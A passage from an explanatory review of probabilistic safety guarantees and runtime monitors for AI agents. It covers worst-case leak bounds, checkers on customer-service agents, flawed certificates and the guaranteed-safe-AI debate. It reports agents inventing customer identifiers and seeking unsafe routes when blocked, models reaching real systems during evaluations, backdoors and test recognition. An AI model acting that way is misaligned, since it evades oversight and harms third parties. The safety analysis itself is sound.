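ProbGuard comes with a theorem that, given enough recorded runs, the computed probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with a chosen confidence. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, a weaker version of the theorem, which covers only the property being monitored, requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs for each household task and each driving scenario, so neither set of tests met the requirement. They acknowledge this and say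 they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data.

The stronger version of the theorem cannot be used for driving because an abstract state such as "no obstacle ahead" can last for thousands of control cycles. The car stays in the same state with a probability above 99.9% per cycle, and some transitions to other states have probabilities below 0.00001. Tiny errors in these probabilities can greatly change the long-run result. For example, the slow machine from earlier has a probability of 0.0000005 per step of finishing its job and the same probability of breaking something. If the learned probability of breaking something is too high by 0.000001, the computed probability of damage is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

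The weaker version avoids this problem by not adding 1 to each count. A transition absent from the records then has probability zero, so the monitor can't warn about a type of accident that nobody has recorded.

Enough runs to reach ε = 0.1 would still be too few for the courier. A hostile corridor where the true probability of staying safe is 0.833 could appear in the model as 0.933, and the monitor would classify it as calm. An engineer can guard against such errors by comparing the lower end of an interval for the probability with the threshold. The courier's log of 150 visits to the calm corridor, 10 of which ended in damage, gives an interval from 0.881 to 0.968. A monitor that uses the lower end would raise an alarm on every calm visit until the engineer has collected more data.

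None of these numbers account for errors from a badly chosen set of predicates. If the stove has a fault that makes it overheat after an hour, and no predicate records how long it has been on, more runs won't make the chain correct. Wang and colleagues name poorly chosen predicates as a main threat to their results.

### Combining risks that may be related

Many language model agents work with files and messages, and their owners worry about leaks of confidential data. A monitor can intercept each tool call and check it against a policy, but it often depends on error-prone programs, such as a classifier that estimates whether a text is confidential. The Google DeepMind paper *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the uncertain outputs of such programs without assuming that their errors are independent.

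In one of their examples, an agent wants to send a summary of two messages to an outside service. The policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message does and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately would allow the call, since both probabilities are below it.

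But the policy concerns the chance that at least one message refers to the company. If the two risks are independent, this chance is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875

so the monitor should block the call. Without that assumption, the chance can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. It is 0.45 if the second message refers to the company only when the first one does. It is 0.70 if the messages never both refer to it, because the two risks then simply add up. A cautious monitor uses 0.70.

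Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the risk when harm requires two safeguards to fail together. Suppose a tool for removing personal data misses a name in 10% of files, and the agent runs it twice on the same file. If the errors were independent, the risk of missing a name both times would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the tool misses the same name each time, the risk is still 0.1.

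The worst case comes from a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of true and false facts. For the two messages, let a be the probability that both refer to the company, b that only the first does, c that only the second does, and d that neither does. The program maximises a + b + c subject to

a + b = 0.45

a + c = 0.25

a + b + c + d = 1

with no negative probabilities. The first two constraints give a + b + c = 0.70 − a, which is largest when a = 0.

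In a longer run, each new file adds a fact and a constraint that describes how the file depends on earlier ones. A copied file is confidential if the original is, a merged file if either source is, and a redacted file if the original is and the redaction failed. In a second example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to a supplier. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The highest possible risk of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while assuming independence gives 0.272. A company that blocks every transfer with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one based on the first number and allow it based on the second.

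### A faster bound and its results

With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, so 30 facts give more than a billion unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose answer may be too high but never too low. It uses only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which is 465 numbers for 30 facts. They first split complex rules into steps with at most two inputs so that these numbers are enough to express every rule.

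The numbers must also form a positive semidefinite matrix, which ensures that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative average square. Every real probability distribution satisfies this condition, so the relaxation can't exclude the true worst case. The relaxation may also allow sets of numbers that no distribution can produce, which makes the bound too high. For the two messages, the constraints printed in the paper would allow a slightly negative probability that both refer to the company, and the bound would be about 0.80 instead of 0.70. Requiring every pair's probability to be at least zero would bring the bound back to 0.70.

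If an engineer knows more about the errors, the program can use this knowledge. Suppose the two messages come from the same conversation, and that if one refers to the company, the other is at least as likely to do so as it would be otherwise. The probability that both do is then at least 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, and the upper bound falls from 0.70 to 0.5875.

In tests on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, the relaxation blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. The relaxation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier method that also makes no independence assumption. A simulation that assumed independent errors missed 30% to 40% of the unsafe actions in one benchmark and 8% to 21% in the other.

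"Unsafe" in these tests means that the exact linear program gave a worst-case risk above the limit, whether or not any data would have leaked. The tests therefore show that the fast bound closely matches the exact one, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates at random. They also left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program would have taken too long.

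The bound itself becomes a problem in longer runs. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 0.05 probability of being confidential, the worst-case probability that at least one is confidential is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. The monitor would block the agent from sending anything unless someone could specify how the risks are related.

The most important assumption is that attackers cannot change the tools' error rates, although they may know those rates and the policy and may give the agent malicious instructions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest justifying this assumption by showing either that the tools read only trusted input or that they are robust to manipulation. Neither is easy to establish for an agent that reads email from strangers. If an attacker can write file A so that redaction always fails, the worst-case risk in the example rises from 0.3 to 1.

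Someone must also specify what each tool does to confidential data. This is simple for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance.

### What blocking costs

The customer service experiment by Sah and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second copy of the same language model that checked each action against the safety rules before the agent took it. If the monitor rejected an action, the agent could revise it up to three times per turn. In the shop tasks, the monitor intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals. Yet the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and within the rules, stayed below 5% in all four combinations of model and task.

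| Model and tasks | Safe success, no checker | Safe success, with checker | Unsafe success, no checker | Unsafe success, with checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Dantas and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, but in every row of the table, safe success was at least as high with the checker as without it. It was close to zero without the checker, and blocking did little to raise it.

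The interception rate is per proposal, but one missed violation makes the whole run unsafe. If an agent proposes ten violations in a run, and the checker catches each independently with probability 0.941, it catches all ten only 54% of the time.

The checker's instructions also required it to approve every tool that searches for data, because the agent needs such tools to identify the customer. This included searches for invented customers, such as the "John Doe" from earlier. Invented identifiers were by far the most common violation in GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs, so the 94.1% probably leaves out most of them.

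Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rates to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes. The John Doe run is poor evidence for this because it had no checker. Sah and colleagues report that blocked agents mostly got stuck, failing to find a safe alternative in about 85% of interventions. The evidence on recovery is thin in places. For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, it comes from only three rejections on safety grounds, none of which led to success.

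The clearest drawback was the extra computation. Runs with the checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without it, partly because the setup also included a separate planning step.

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and rate the certainty of the finding as very low. The two models are also small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger model might recover more often after a rejection. As a counterexample, Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

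A program can catch some violations without a language model. Sah and colleagues propose one that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. It would also have to accept details from the customer's messages, or it would block the customer's first lookup. It would have rejected the identifier John Doe without estimating any probability.

Blocking also requires a good alternative. If the courier's rival always interferes, a threshold of 0.9 rules out both the long route, at 0.833, and the short one, at 0.889. The parcel then stays at the start unless the owner has provided a third option, such as handing it to a person.

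## Judging a claimed guarantee

Suppose the company that wants to use the courier agent receives a certificate from the supplier: "This courier damages a parcel with probability at most 0.08." The evidence is a log of 1,800 deliveries by the long route, in which the courier damaged 120 parcels. The upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.079, so the arithmetic is correct. Before relying on the number, the company should ask six questions:

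1. Which version of the agent does the claim cover?
2. Which requirement did the supplier check?
3. Which model of the world does the claim rest on, and how did the supplier validate it?
4. Which threats did the supplier leave out?
5. Is the number a sound bound or an estimate?
6. Which changes would void the result?

### Where the courier's certificate fails

An agent's version includes everything that affects its actions. For a language model, that means the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the program that reads its replies, as well as the weights. The supplier recorded the log with version 1 of the courier, which always took the long route. The company is buying version 2, which has had more training and takes the short route with probability 0.2 whenever it is at start. The short route damages the parcel with probability 0.111, so the bound for version 2 is

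0.2 × 0.111 + 0.8 × 0.079 ≈ 0.085

which is over the limit.

The supplier also counted a parcel as damaged only if the recipient complained, so 0.079 is a bound on the probability of a complaint. If recipients complain about 80% of damaged parcels, the bound on the probability of damage is 0.079/0.8, or about 0.099. The certificate doesn't cover the company's other limit, a delivery probability of at least 0.9.

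The certificate is based on a model in which each delivery is an independent draw with the same probability of damage. But the 1,800 deliveries took place on 60 days, 30 a day, and a wet floor can spoil several parcels on the same day. If the correlation between two deliveries on the same day is 0.05, the log gives only as much information as 1,800 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 735 independent deliveries, and the upper end rises to about 0.087. The supplier could have used the log to test for this correlation, because the number of damaged parcels per day should have a variance of about 1.9 if the deliveries are independent and about 4.6 if the correlation is 0.05.

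The rival stayed away on all 60 days. If it interferes at every corridor step, the courier damages the parcel with probability 0.167, as computed earlier. Interference on about 1% of visits would use up the certificate's margin. "At most 0.08, provided that nobody interferes" would be an honest claim, but the certificate omits the condition.

The 0.079 is a valid statistical bound only if the supplier fixed the number of deliveries in advance. The certificate omits whether it did, as well as the confidence level. Even with perfect data, the upper bound is too low in up to 2.5% of such studies, so a supplier that issues one certificate for each of 50 buildings should expect up to 1.25 false ones.

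### Changes that void the result

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| retraining or a new prompt | the policy's choices | solve the model for the new policy, or make new test runs |
| a new tool | the list of actions and unsafe states | extend the model and the list of threats, then redo the analysis |
| a new building | the transition probabilities | collect new data |
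| a new rival | the assumption that nobody interferes | add the rival to the model as a player |

After retraining, a result computed from a model is easier to update than a count of complete runs. An engineer can use the courier's table to solve the equations for version 2 in seconds. The supplier's log is of little use for updating the result because it contains no deliveries by the short route.

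An agent's behaviour may change without notice because a provider updates the language model or because the agent's memory fills up. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that mainly concern whether a result stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. They call for renewed evidence after deployment. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it plans to make and how it will test them.

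The company can also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the certificate, for example 25 or more damaged parcels in the next 200 deliveries. If the damage probability is 0.08, a count that high occurs by chance about 2% of the time. If a rival has moved in and always interferes, the chance is about 96%. The test would often miss a smaller change, such as a rise in the damage probability to 0.1.

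### A false assumption in the evaluations of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when a basic assumption about a test environment was wrong. The company had given its Claude models exercises that required them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

| Assumed | True |
| --- | --- |
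| The environment was a simulation without internet access, as the prompt stated. | A misconfiguration gave the machines live internet access. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew. |
| The target was an invented company. | In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real website. |
| The software registry that one model used was part of the simulation. | It was the public registry PyPI, and 15 real systems ran the malicious package that the model uploaded. |

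Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The six runs involved three organisations in total. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic discovered it in July.

Suppose an engineer had modelled these exercises as an MDP and asked for the probability of harm outside the test. The model would have had no transition from the test network to the internet, so a model checker would have returned 0, which is the correct answer for that model. Finding the missing transition required examining the machines. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the mistake sooner. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of the assumptions behind a guarantee, including who tested each one and when.

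### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The courier's world fits in a table with four rows. Researchers disagree about whether similar guarantees could cover AI systems that work in almost any setting. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide them. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
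- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the courier, these are the table, the formula P≤0.08 [ F damaged ] and the model checker.

The main argument is that testing can't provide enough assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding without the trigger, and a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Even accurate test results can become outdated. An autonomous car may drive a million miles safely, but human drivers could become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

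Dalrymple and colleagues infer from a million safe miles that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is too optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The correction strengthens their argument, since testing would require even more miles.

They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for modelling, but 0.4% is an observed frequency, not something engineers proved about each bridge.

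The definition of "guaranteed" covers both sound upper bounds on the probability of harm and estimates of such bounds that approach the right value as computing time increases. An estimate can be far off when the program stops, as with the slow machine for which value iteration gave half the true risk. Anyone who receives a guarantee therefore still needs to find out whether its number is a bound or an estimate.

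### What the critics object to

The definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Critics reply that nobody can build such a model for the most serious risks. One proposed use is a DNA synthesis machine that accepts an order only if the order's risk of harmful use is bounded. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic's talk, argues that the biology needed for this is far beyond the state of the art, partly because about 40% of RNA is still unknown.

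Formal verification has so far succeeded on much narrower problems. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out errors in the design's logic, but it could not show whether the parachute would open or a component would fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a model can be made conservative by including harmful outcomes that can't really occur. The courier's worst-case rival is an example, but with that rival in the model, neither route meets the requirement. For a general AI system that can affect almost anything, a conservative model might rule out nearly every useful action.

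A second objection is that "harm" has no formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once, possibly weighted by how plausible they are. Weighting can hide a failure under one definition. Suppose the courier damages 6.7% of parcels if only visible damage counts and 9% if hidden faults count too. With equal weights, the average is 7.85%, which is within a limit of 8%, even though the second figure exceeds it. A cautious verifier would require the courier to pass under both definitions.

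The third objection is network size. In the experiments described earlier, the largest networks with sound bounds have about 33,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

### Verifying a gatekeeper or the output

Proponents have a good answer to the objection about size, which is to verify a gatekeeper instead of the network. A gatekeeper is a runtime monitor that allows only actions that meet the specification. Suppose the courier's network has billions of weights, and a gatekeeper uses the courier's table to compute the damage probability of each proposed route. It allows the long route, where the probability is 0.067, and blocks the short one, where it is 0.111. The guarantee then holds whatever the network proposes.

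The guarantee still depends on the table being right and on the courier having no way around the gatekeeper. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations show how easily people can be wrong about the second condition. The gatekeeper must also add up risks over the whole run. If a run has 20 actions and the gatekeeper allows a risk of 0.005 for each, the total can reach 0.1. To keep the total within 0.08, it can allow at most 0.004 per action.

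Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a related design for control systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The guarantee covers the combined system, so an unverifiable main controller may still be acceptable if the monitor switches to the backup in time. The design works only where a safe backup exists, and for many decisions no action is clearly safe.

Another option is to verify what the AI system produces. A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small trusted checker can then check each line of the proof. Checking is comparatively easy even when finding the proof is very hard, as with the courier's supermartingale certificate. *Provably Safe AI*, a proponent's talk, describes a variant for networks that have learned an algorithm. In a toy example, an automated method turned a network that adds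 numbers into Python code, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers.

This approach suits software because a program has an exact meaning. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, withstood long attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. A customer email or a medical recommendation has no such exact meaning, and its effects depend on what people do with it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

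Gatekeepers and checked outputs therefore mostly solve the problem of size, but the problems of modelling the world and defining harm remain. Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, acknowledges that as verification grows, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She also lists as unsolved the problem of giving buyers good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are using.

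*Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs. But evidence that drugs are safe comes largely from trials, so the analogy supports statistical bounds more than proofs.

### What became of the UK programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put these ideas into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

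In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its plan to give one team £18 million to develop machine learning for this workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary capabilities would therefore probably arrive without the programme's help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

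In the updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann, the new programme director, moves the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof, and states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models and assumptions, and a separate team will attack each result.

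ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not to a failed attempt to verify a general system, so the change is weak evidence that the original idea can't work. The programme now starts with software, where even critics accept that formal methods are useful. Success there would be little evidence that anyone can model biology or define harm.

### How strong the evidence on language model agents is

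Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from their survey with GRADE, a method from medicine that rates how close a reported figure probably is to the true one. The levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these four problems it has: weak study design, conflicting results, a test setting too far from real use, and too little data. Seven claims ended at Very Low and two at Moderate. The table shows six of the nine.

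| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| over 90% of translations into temporal logic are well-formed | at least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL have the right meaning | one benchmark | Very Low |
| runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
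| a probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | one study | Very Low |
| blocking unsafe actions reduces safe success | one study | Very Low |

A grade of Very Low means that better studies would probably produce substantially different figures. It doesn't mean that the claims are false, and no grade shows whether a claim describes its source correctly. In the study behind the last row, as shown earlier, safe success was never lower with the checker than without it.

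The grades are also generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that starting point to lower every grade by one level. But Low is two levels below High on their own scale, so every grade should drop by two, which would make all nine claims Very Low.

The two Moderate claims don't help much in judging a guarantee, because a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning and a newer agent may score above 60%. None of the nine claims bounds how often a deployed agent causes harm.

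### Probabilities in safety cases

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. According to Mirto and colleagues, research on regulating agents relies mainly on such cases and on analysis of the rules. For medical devices with AI, they find that regulators expect evidence throughout the product's life, traceable records and control of changes. Some of these expectations are binding, such as the European Union's rules on monitoring devices after sale, while the FDA's guidance on managing AI software over its lifetime is still a draft. They concern records and procedures more than a maximum probability of failure. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA asks for proofs of particular properties, not for probabilities.

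Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to contain numbers, so that society can set limits on how many harmful events of each severity may occur per year. Such a number has to include the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose the courier's supplier corrects all the other faults in the certificate, but the company still sees a 10% chance that a rival has moved in and always interferes. Its bound on the probability of damage is then

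0.9 × 0.079 + 0.1 × 0.167 ≈ 0.088

which is over the limit again.

The effect is much larger for very small probabilities. If a supplier claims a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the agent fails once in 100 runs, the overall probability is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A tighter proof would hardly change the overall probability, but testing the model's assumptions could.
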